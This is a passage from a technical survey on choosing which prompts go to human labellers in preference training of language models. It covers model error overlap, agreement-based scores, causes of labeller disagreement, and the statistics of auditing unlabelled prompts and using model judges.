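Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and random, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of their chosen answers. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. They studied only multiple-choice questions and did not establish why κ rose.

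Similarity also affects models that act as labellers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A pseudo-labeller that resembles the policy may therefore approve the policy's errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on another model's labels improved more when the two models made different mistakes.

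Ding's small comparison across providers supports the same conclusion. It used 46 GPQA questions and compared gpt-4.1 with each of three Claude models on the questions both got wrong. Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as gpt-4.1 on 10 of 15 questions, Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would produce a match about 30–40% of the time, allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters, so the Opus result could be luck. All four models got six of the questions wrong, though a faulty answer key could explain some of those.

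These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because the rates have different denominators. Suppose a second model is wrong on a quarter of the questions where the first repeats an error, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The overlap is then 15% of the first model's repeated errors, and requiring the second model's samples to be unanimous too would lower it further. On the other 85%, the second model answers differently, usually correctly, which exposes the disagreement. Free-text questions also allow far more wrong answers than four-option questions do, so matching errors are rarer.

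One comparison model is therefore well worth using on factual prompts, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that even one less than half the size of the model under test could help. A third or fourth model adds less. If every available model shares 10% of the policy's repeated errors, using more of them will not expose those errors.

### What agreement is good for

Despite its failures, agreement still helps predict whether an answer is correct. Althoubi used the entropy of eight sampled answers and got an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of eight models. Zhang and colleagues found 0.61 to 0.85 for self-consistency, and call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". Ding compared self-consistency on 50 GPQA questions with the model's stated confidence and with the probability it gave to its answer being true. Self-consistency had the highest correlation with correctness, but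 the sample was too small to separate the three reliably.

Sampling can also reveal uncertainty that a single response doesn't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. At temperature 1, a model that gives D a probability above 0.999 should produce it all five times in at least 99.5% of cases, so the samples probably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature. If so, the example shows that a developer can get more information by changing how samples are drawn, and that a single confident token is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

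Scoring by agreement need not take many samples. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms. The rule used an average of 20 samples instead of 50 and produced wrong majorities at the same rate. A developer scoring a large pool of prompts could stop early on most of them and use the remaining samples on the doubtful ones.

If two samples give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, but matching answers can still both be wrong. Ranking prompts by disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to choose which factual prompts people should see first. Treating all answers below a disagreement threshold as correct requires a separate estimate of their error rate, which ranged from about 14% to nearly half in the experiments above.

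### From factual answers to preferences

The argument about fixed weights applies to preferences as much as to facts, because it does not depend on there being a right answer. Ten samples from a policy can agree in flattering the user as easily as they can agree on a wrong date. The measured error rates do not carry over to preferences, because a request for advice has no answer key, and an accurate response can still be worse than another if it is rude, too long or irrelevant.

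For preferences, the closest counterpart to a repeated error is a pair on which every reward model favours the worse response. None of these experiments measured how common such pairs are. In the earlier AERO result, the labeller rejected nearly a quarter of the committee's confident pseudo-labels, which suggests that they are not rare. However, that labeller was itself a model, so some of its rejections may have been wrong.

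Kim and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a subjective judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs by hand. A model's error is its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. Suppose two models and one person each rate a résumé's true fit with independent noise of the same size. The models' mistakes are unrelated, but their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5, since an unusually harsh human rating makes both models' ratings look too high. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce the effect. The same problem arises when a developer measures shared errors between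 reward models against single preference labels.

Preference labels also limit how well any measure of confidence can score. Althoubi calculates this limit for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are indistinguishable from wrong ones. A preference label answers a question with two options. Suppose a committee knows which response people prefer on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, making it right 75% of the time. A third of its right answers are then lucky, and even a perfect measure of confidence would reach an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. With ten options and the same accuracy, the limit would be 0.98. An AUROC of 0.75 for committee agreement would therefore be fairly close to the best possible on preference pairs, but mediocre on a ten-option test.

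## Prompts on which people themselves disagree

For some prompts, people disagree about which response is better. Such a prompt may still get a high acquisition score because the samples or the reward models differ, but another label only adds one more person's opinion. The remedy depends on why people disagree.

### Four causes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined verdicts. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs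 and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, often assigning several to one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, unclear requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The examples below are theirs, regrouped under four causes.

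| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes the server, the other shows a command prompt | A clarifying question |
| Taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems | Several labels per prompt |
| Contested values | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: one response rejects the idea, the other lists some | A written rule |
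| Labeller error | How to find a generator of a multiplicative group: one response offers a sieve for finding primes | A better labeller |

When a request is underspecified, the developer can add the missing detail and have people judge the pair again, or train the policy to ask the user for it. Labels from a simulated labeller may discourage asking. On unclear requests, a language-model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations, and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant.

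When people disagree because their tastes differ, collecting several labels shows how many prefer each response. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that active learning usually assumes each item has one true label and the labeller always gives it. Without those assumptions, the developer has to choose who labels each prompt as well as which prompts to label. Five people with similar backgrounds may agree on a pair of responses that a wider group would disagree about.

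More labels on contested values would measure the majority's view, but the developer would still have to decide whether to follow it. A written rule makes that decision explicit, for example by requiring the policy to refuse whenever a substantial minority considers an answer unsafe. Labellers can then judge whether a response follows the rule, and they should disagree less about that.

Expert labellers can catch a wrong algorithm, but their judgments also depend on taste. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the easier pairs, where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

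A vote count alone does not show why people disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post or that people draw the line in different places. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish these explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Labellers who reverse themselves add noise, but if two labellers give opposite answers both times, they probably want different things.

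### How reward models treat a split vote

Ideally, a reward model would predict about 0.5 for a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models do not. One of their models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, predicted a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response. The scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average difference was 1.34, closer to that for a clear win than to that for a tie.

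Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. For all the ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, using a small gap in predicted reward to detect sharply divided pairs was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.49. This is probably because the models' only input is the text, and a feature such as length can be clearly preferred in some pairs but divide people in others.

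If all members of a committee rate longer responses higher, they will agree on a pair that differs in length even when people disagree about it, so the prompt is never sent to a labeller. AERO's ambiguity filter would also miss the prompt, because the committee doesn't rate the two responses as close.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each response's reward, and flags a pair when the spreads are large compared with the difference between the means. This raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.62 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without reducing accuracy in predicting the preferred response. A model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These detectors are better than guessing, but too weak to determine how to handle a single prompt.

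### A split among five labellers and among fifty

The most even split possible among five labellers is three to two. To compare that with 25 to 25, let p be the share of people who prefer response A, and suppose that every value of p is equally likely before any labels arrive. Bayes' rule then gives p a Beta distribution whose parameters are the votes for A plus one and the votes for B plus one.

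| | 3 to 2 | 25 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of p | Beta(4, 3) | Beta(26, 26) |
| Estimated share preferring A | 57% | 50% |
| 95% range | 22% to 88% | 37% to 63% |
| Chance that at least two thirds of people favour the same response | 42% | Under 2% |
| Change in the estimate from one more label | 5 points up or 7 down | 1 point up or down |

A three-to-two vote is weak evidence that people are divided. Even if 80% of people prefer A, five labellers will split three to two, one way or the other, about 26% of the time. A sixth label can still noticeably change the estimate of p, the share of people who prefer A. After a 25-to-25 vote, the developer knows that people are divided, and the next label will barely change the estimate. By the mutual-information measure used for committees, the next label carries about 0.066 nats of information about p after the three-to-two vote and 0.010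 after the 25-to-25 vote.

These figures assume that the labellers are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, and they don't account for who the labellers are. If the disagreement is between known groups, such as doctors and patients, recording each labeller's role is more useful than collecting a fifty-first anonymous vote.

At $2 a label, fifty labels on one pair cost $100, enough to label fifty other prompts once each. That may be reasonable for a pair that represents a whole class of decisions, such as when to refuse medical questions. For an ordinary prompt, a developer could start with two or three labels and buy more only if they conflict.

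### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Before buying labels, the developer has only the models' outputs to judge from. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that the distribution of a model's answers is not enough to tell whether the question is ambiguous or the model is ignorant. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly among three options. If the question is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, the model may be close to the truth, because several answers are right. The same even spread shows ignorance if the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, since only insulin is right.

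A committee of reward models has the same weakness. Suppose half the models are certain that people prefer A, half are certain that people prefer B, and people are evenly split. The average prediction is exactly right, yet mutual information is at its maximum. More labels would eventually move every model's prediction towards 0.5, but the developer would have paid for them without improving the average. In Tomov and colleagues' tests on questions with several right answers, scores based on sampled answers and on ensembles did little better than chance at detecting a model's errors.

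One way to tell an ambiguous question from one the model can't answer is to vary the prompt. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* has a language model write several clarified versions of a question and then samples answers to each. For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. If the answers are consistent within each version but differ between versions, the question is ambiguous. If they vary within a single version, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

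Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary and can be misleading. For example, a model might give the end date of the American version of *The Office* for the British one too, which would hide the ambiguity. Their method groups the clarified questions by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.63, which is still poor but slightly above the 0.61 of the best method that used answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens.

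Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Is a Clarification?* that the measure depend on what the model knows. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. They ask the model several times for all plausible answers, have it write a clarified question for each, and keep the answers it gives again when asked the clarified question. Counting interpretations, as Nahum and colleagues do, is better for finding out whether a request is unclear to people. Tang and colleagues' count is more useful for deciding whether the policy knows enough to ask which film the user means.

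Selection by disagreement can miss an ambiguous prompt like this one. If the model has learned about only one of the films, it gives the same name in every sample, so response disagreement is zero. More generally, the spread of sampled answers is a poor indicator of ambiguity. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), semantic entropy detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 on one benchmark, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used the model's internal state.

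Most of this work uses factual questions, and none of it tests whether labellers would disagree about which of two responses is better. A developer can test this by having several people label a small sample, then adding a clarification to each prompt they disagree on and asking them again. If they now agree, the request was unclear. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be taste or values.

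### From simulated labels to a crowd

Zhou and Biyik's robot-control experiments show what can happen to active selection when real people replace a simulated labeller. With simulated labels and mutual information as the score, three of their five methods clearly learned faster from selected pairs than from random ones. Between 5% and 15% of the simulated labels were wrong.

They then switched to labels that earlier researchers had collected from a crowd. Across five runs of each of the 12 tasks, no method did better on average with active selection than with random selection. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd had several conflicting sets of preferences, which models designed for one labeller could not represent. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the crowd's labels may simply have been noisier than the simulated ones.

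Active selection has also failed where human disagreement could not be the cause, because the labels were simulated. Zhou and Biyik scored pairs by vote disagreement, and their own method did much worse with active selection than with random selection on two tasks, one with a robotic hand twirling a pen and the other in a large maze. A developer whose scheme does worse than random selection should check the acquisition score before blaming the labellers.

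### Filtering out contested prompts

Dataset builders often discard disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because labellers could not reach a consensus, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) dropped pairs with tied votes. The public release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out items with high disagreement. In all three cases people had already judged the items, so filtering made the data cleaner but did not reduce the labelling work.

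To save money, the developer has to predict which pairs will divide annotators before paying for labels. Suppose 11% of pairs are sharply divisive, as in MultiPref, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.62. If its scores for divisive pairs and for other pairs are normally distributed with equal spread, dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest scores removes only about a third of the divisive ones. Roughly five in six of the dropped pairs would not have been sharply divisive, so much of the saving comes from discarding useful comparisons.

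Filtering is easier to justify in evaluation. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. Labellers would probably have disagreed about whether to comply or refuse on 21 of them, but the judge always preferred the response that complied. A model designed to refuse such requests would lose points for doing so. Removing those prompts from the general score and testing refusals separately gives a fairer comparison.

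Dropping a contested prompt from training does not make the policy neutral on it, because the policy will still answer when a user asks, and its answer will depend on its pretraining and on labels for other prompts. People then have no say in that answer, even though the developer never decided what it should be. This also affects some topics more than others, because safety and refusals accounted for many of the disagreements in MultiPref.

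Majority voting keeps the prompt but can still discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

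Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce about 80% of prompts with two or more majority-supported responses. The observed 79% therefore does not support Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the extra responses represent distinct cultural views. It does show that forcing labellers to pick one winner would have hidden their acceptance of many other responses.

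Filtering is therefore easiest to justify for matters of taste, where users lose little if the filter drops a pair of equally good poems. Contested values need a written rule, and unclear requests need clarification, so a developer should take those prompts out of the ordinary labelling queue without discarding them. Counting the removed prompts by topic also helps, since a filter that drops 5% of the whole pool could drop half of the prompts about refusals.

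## How much human checking the agreed prompts still need

Suppose a labelling round contains 10,000 prompts. The selection rule marks 3,000 as disputed and skips the other 7,000 because the sampled responses or the reward models agree. People still have to check some of the 7,000, because labels on the disputed prompts don't show how often the agreed responses are bad. The number of checks depends mainly on the rarest error the developer needs to rule out.

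In the calculations below, an error is an agreed response that a person would reject. A developer who trains on pseudo-labels can instead count pairs where people would prefer the response that the pseudo-label ranks lower, and the arithmetic is the same.

### Why labels on disputed prompts are not enough

Suppose people check all 3,000 disputed prompts, reject 900 of the responses, and leave the other 7,000 unchecked. Those 7,000 responses could all be good or all be bad, so the error rate for the whole round could be anywhere from 9% to 79%.

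Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that for any filter that decides which items people see, the only upper bound on misses that always holds without labels from the excluded pool is the size of that pool. Their examples come from document search, where a miss is a relevant document that nobody reads, but the proof applies to any yes-or-no property that people can check.

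Extrapolating from disputed prompts can underestimate how often people would reject responses to agreed prompts, because a model can repeat the same error across samples. If people reject 40% of responses to the most disputed prompts and 20% of responses to moderately disputed ones, a developer might expect a rate near zero on agreed prompts. But in a test by Ding, gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers to science questions were wrong 48% of the time.

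To measure the error rate directly, the developer can fix the threshold, draw prompts at random from the 7,000, and have people check the responses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other design needs far fewer checks. If a pool of N items contains no errors, showing that it has fewer than m takes on the order of N/m checks from that pool, even if the procedure chooses each check based on earlier results and has human labels for every disputed prompt. With N = 7,000 and m = 70, N/m is 100, and a simple random audit needs about 300 checks for 95% confidence.

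### What 300 random checks establish

If a share p of the agreed responses is bad, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.99%, or about 70 of the 7,000 prompts. Accounting for the fact that no prompt is checked twice lowers the bound slightly, to 68 prompts. One error in the 300 checks raises it to 1.6%, or 110 prompts.

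If people find 12 errors in 300 checks, the estimated error rate is 4%, or 280 prompts. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300), or 1.13 percentage points, so the normal approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 125 to 435 prompts. The exact binomial limits are about 146 and 481. The exact limits are safer because the approximation understates the upper limit, which matters most here.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), language models reviewed the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark twice, and experts settled 107 disagreements. People then rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the models agreed, without seeing the earlier labels, and changed two labels. Both changes were among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149. The raw error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%, but weighting each group by its size gives (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. This estimate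 is still very uncertain because even in another group, where 40 checks found no errors, the checks rule out only error rates above about 7.5%.

Checks aimed at suspicious items need to be weighted in the error-rate estimate or left out of it. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), auditors checked 293 random records and 25 others that a model had labelled with low confidence. They used only the random records to estimate the error rate. The auditors could see the model's labels, so the paper reports its measured precision as an upper limit. Hiding the model's verdict from auditors, as in the cybersecurity audit, avoids this problem.

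The bounds also assume that people judge every response correctly. If they notice only 80% of bad responses, 300 checks that find no errors limit the true error rate to about 1.24% instead of 0.99%. Conversely, if people wrongly reject 4% of good responses, 300 checks of a pool with no errors would produce about 12 rejections. A second person should therefore look at each rejected response before the developer acts on the result.

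### Rare errors set the size of the audit

A 300-prompt audit gives a reasonable picture of common errors but can miss rare ones. If seven of the 7,000 agreed responses recommend a dangerous drug dose, 300 random checks miss all seven about 74% of the time. The table shows how many checks are needed to rule out lower error rates, assuming the checkers find no errors.

| Random checks without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors among 7,000 prompts |
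|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 665 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 207 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 21 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 7 |

The number of checks needed depends on the error rate the developer can tolerate. The size of the pool hardly matters unless the checks cover much of it. For these 7,000 prompts, about 2,200 checks would limit the errors to seven, because they would cover almost a third of the pool. A bound that also applies to future prompts of the same kind still requires 3,000 checks.

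The most serious kind of error usually determines the size of the audit, because seventy clumsy responses may be acceptable when seven dangerous ones are not. Fewer checks are needed if we know where such errors can occur. If dangerous doses can appear only in 500 medical prompts, finding no errors in a random sample of 156 of them limits the number of dangerous responses to seven. This depends on identifying the medical prompts correctly, since a dosage question misclassified as cooking would not get the extra checks.

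Developers who check results as they arrive may want to stop as soon as the error rate looks low, but doing so invalidates an ordinary confidence range. A confidence sequence is a range that stays valid however often they look, but it requires more checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on 30,908 image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Two versions of its method needed a median of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. A fixed-size audit would need roughly 740, but the developer would have to choose that number in advance.

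### A new audit for each policy

An audit describes one policy's responses under one selection rule. After the next training update, the policy gives different responses and a different set of prompts falls below the threshold. When Wang and colleagues trained on majority answers, the accuracy of those answers fell before the policy's performance did, so an audit from the first round would soon have overstated their accuracy.

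The developer also needs a new audit after using the results of the last one to change the rule. If nine of the 12 errors involve unit conversions, the developer might send all such prompts to people. The same 300 checks can't show how well the new rule works, because the developer designed it around the errors they revealed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this even when the developer learns only whether a rule passed or failed. The old labels can still go into training or help design the next rule, but measuring that rule's error rate requires a fresh random sample.

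*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) used 458 labels to find that a model's confidence was systematically wrong for answers longer than 1,018 tokens, a problem nobody had anticipated. A separate sample of 572 answers confirmed it. A program that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens, presumably the ones cut short by a length limit, catches almost the same group without any human labels.

The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with each round. With ten independent audits at 95% confidence, it can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds together, a developer can use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number of checks needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to about 530 per audit.

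### Two responses with the same flaw

Ordinary preference labels are unsuitable for these audits. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward, so a flaw that lowers both rewards equally doesn't change which response a labeller is likely to prefer, however serious the flaw is. When both responses recommend the same dangerous dose, the labeller can only choose the one with the better explanation, and training on that label teaches the policy to present the dangerous dose more clearly.

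An absolute rating can reveal the flaw because the person judges one response on its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that model judges scoring single answers may miss small differences, and that their scores may shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes. Neither problem matters much when a person answers a simple question such as "Would it be acceptable to send this to a user?" But a rating does not provide the pair of responses that DPO needs.

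When a person corrects an error in a response, the corrected version becomes the preferred half of a training pair and the original becomes the rejected half. Writing corrections takes longer than rating, so it makes sense to request them only for responses that people have already rejected.

The developer can also have a labeller compare the agreed response with one from another model, an older version of the policy or a trusted reference, which exposes the flaw if only one response has it. But the labeller might prefer the second response just because it's shorter, and the two models might share the error. This method produces training pairs with little effort, but it is a poor way to measure an error rate. For an audit, it is better to rate a random sample first and then correct the responses that people reject.

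### Checking some prompts more often than others

A developer may want one estimate for the whole round without checking all prompts equally often. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this while keeping the estimate unbiased. Each prompt gets a probability of being checked, usually higher where the model is less certain, and the estimate corrects for those probabilities:

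estimate = (1/n) Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ / πᵢ ].

Here fᵢ is the model's predicted chance that response i is bad, Yᵢ is 1 if a person rejects the response and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is the probability that a person checks it, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise.

Take a group of agreed prompts for which the model predicts a 10% chance of a bad response, the true chance is 4%, and the developer checks 5% of them. A prompt that nobody checks contributes the prediction, 0.1. A checked response that proves good contributes 0.1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.9, and one that proves bad contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.05 = 18.1. The average contribution is

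0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.96 × −1.9 + 0.04 × 18.1) = 0.04.

The estimate is right on average even though the prediction is wrong, because each human check counts for twenty prompts. With a hard threshold, humans never check agreed prompts, so nothing corrects the model's predictions for them.

Very small probabilities of checking also cause problems. If the developer checks a group with probability 0.001, one unexpected error counts a thousand times and can outweigh all the other results. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based rule with uniform sampling. With a budget of 1,000 checks for 10,000 prompts and an equal mix of the two rules, every prompt has at least a 5% chance of being checked, however confident the model is.

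In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than an estimate that used no model predictions. An audit would probably save much less. Suppose 4% of agreed responses and 30% of disputed ones are bad, and the model already predicts those two averages. When disagreement separates good responses from bad only this well, the most precise estimate still comes from giving agreed prompts about half the checks. With 1,000 checks, that split is as precise as about 1,190 checks spread uniformly.

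The method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, that the developer records each probability before getting the label, and that human verdicts are correct. Its confidence intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation, which fails when errors are rare. If the model predicts no errors and people find none, the formula gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty, so the developer should use the exact bound instead.

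Active sampling can also give less precise estimates than uniform sampling when the probabilities come from an overconfident model, as Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They propose collecting some initial labels, estimating how large the model's errors are, and choosing a mix of active and uniform sampling that allows for mistakes in those estimates. When they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human annotation, the mix was almost never worse than either method alone. The method's guarantee holds only for large samples, and the results depend on how much error the developer allows for.

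### When a model may decide

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, address the different problem of when a model may give a preference label in place of a person. Their model judge decides a pair only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the pair gets no model label. To measure confidence, they prompt the judge several times with example labels, ideally from a different person each time, and average its predictions.

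They set the threshold with about 500 human-labelled pairs. Starting from the strictest threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it would decide, and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold until the bound would exceed the disagreement rate the target allows. For a target of 90% agreement and a 10% chance of missing it, 12 disagreements in 200 pairs would pass. Sixteen would fail, even though that is 8%, because the true rate could easily be above 10%.

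On summaries of Reddit posts, the method decided 56% of pairs and met its target of 90% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in only 42% of splits. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the method decided 63% of these pairs and met the target in 91% of splits.

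The guarantee assumes that the 500 pairs are a random sample of the pairs the judge will see, so labels from disputed prompts do not qualify if the judge will decide agreed ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some models and tested on responses from others, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but they did not test new topics in this way. The guarantee also covers only the average agreement rate, so a judge could reach 90% while getting every pair on a rare topic wrong. And because it covers only comparisons, even perfect agreement with people would not reveal a flaw that both responses share.

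### How many labels a model judge can save

A developer could have a model judge rate all 7,000 agreed responses and use human checks on some of them to correct the judge's biases. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model's responses are good, this can at best halve the number of human checks, however many verdicts the judge gives. Their result assumes that people and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts, that people check a random sample, and that the final estimate must be unbiased.

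With a judge's help, reaching the same precision takes at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of human checks, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Under these conditions, ρ² cannot exceed one half. Suppose 4% of agreed responses are bad, and the judge flags 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It agrees with people 93.6% of the time, but ρ² is about 0.17, so it can reduce 300 human checks only to about 248. A judge that approved every response would agree with people 96% of the time but would not reduce the number of human checks.

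The condition is especially hard to avoid on agreed prompts. If 96% of the responses are good, a judge must agree with people more than 96% of the time to make more than a twofold saving possible. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the evaluated model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises from a twofold saving to a fourfold one. Larger savings are therefore possible where judging a response is much easier than producing it, as it may be when the judge has a reference answer.

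Jung and colleagues accept a known amount of disagreement and don't require an unbiased estimate, so their results don't contradict this limit. But Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge that abstains can distort a measured score if it abstains more often when the evaluated model performs well than when it performs badly, or the reverse.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found even smaller savings in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions and used human labels to correct for each judge's error rates. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on the image benchmark MMMU-Pro. In the best pairing, where GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, human checks alone would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet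 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

Part of this poor result comes from the correction method, which must estimate the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers separately. The estimator that Dorner and colleagues analyse gives little weight to an uninformative judge, so at its best setting it is at least as precise as human checks alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in its estimate, and notes that most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as true or apply informal corrections.

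Choi and colleagues had more success using the model's stated confidence to organise random checks. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and sampled each group at random, which gives a valid estimate even if the confidence is unreliable. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 when every group got the same number. In the running example, agreed prompts make up 70% of the round, so they would be badly undersampled if the disputed prompts were divided into many small groups and every group got the same number of checks.

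### A budget for one labelling round

The following budget divides the equivalent of 2,000 human labels among the 10,000 prompts. It assumes that 500 of the agreed prompts are medical, that people reject 12 responses in the random audit, and that each correction counts as five labels. No experiment has tested this division, so it is only a starting point.

| Use | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First labels on disputed prompts | 1,240 | These prompts offer different responses to compare, so a preference label can teach the policy something |
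| Random audit of agreed prompts | 300 | If people find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% |
| Extra audit of agreed medical prompts | 160 | If people find no dangerous errors, at most seven of the 500 responses are dangerous |
| Corrections of rejected responses | 60 | Twelve corrections provide training pairs that the policy's own samples could not |
| Second labels on disputed prompts | 200 | These show how often labellers disagree |
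| Rechecks of rejected responses | 40 | Three more opinions on each of the 12 help remove false alarms |

Disputed prompts get 62% of the budget, the audits and corrections get 26%, and repeat labels get 12%. The budget excludes a calibrated model judge because 500 calibration labels would take a quarter of the money. That expense makes more sense if the judge will be used to label tens of thousands of similar pairs.

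The developer should change the split between agreed and disputed prompts if the audit finds that agreed responses are nearly as bad as disputed ones. If 4% of agreed responses and 30% of disputed ones are bad, a check on a disputed prompt is more than seven times as likely to find a bad response. If the rates are 20% and 30%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. The acquisition score is then of little use, and the developer would do better to choose prompts at random from the whole round. About 70% of those labels would fall on agreed prompts and could also serve as the audit, provided that people also record whether each response is acceptable. Choosing at random also makes sense if a random control shows that labelling disputed prompts first does not improve the policy.

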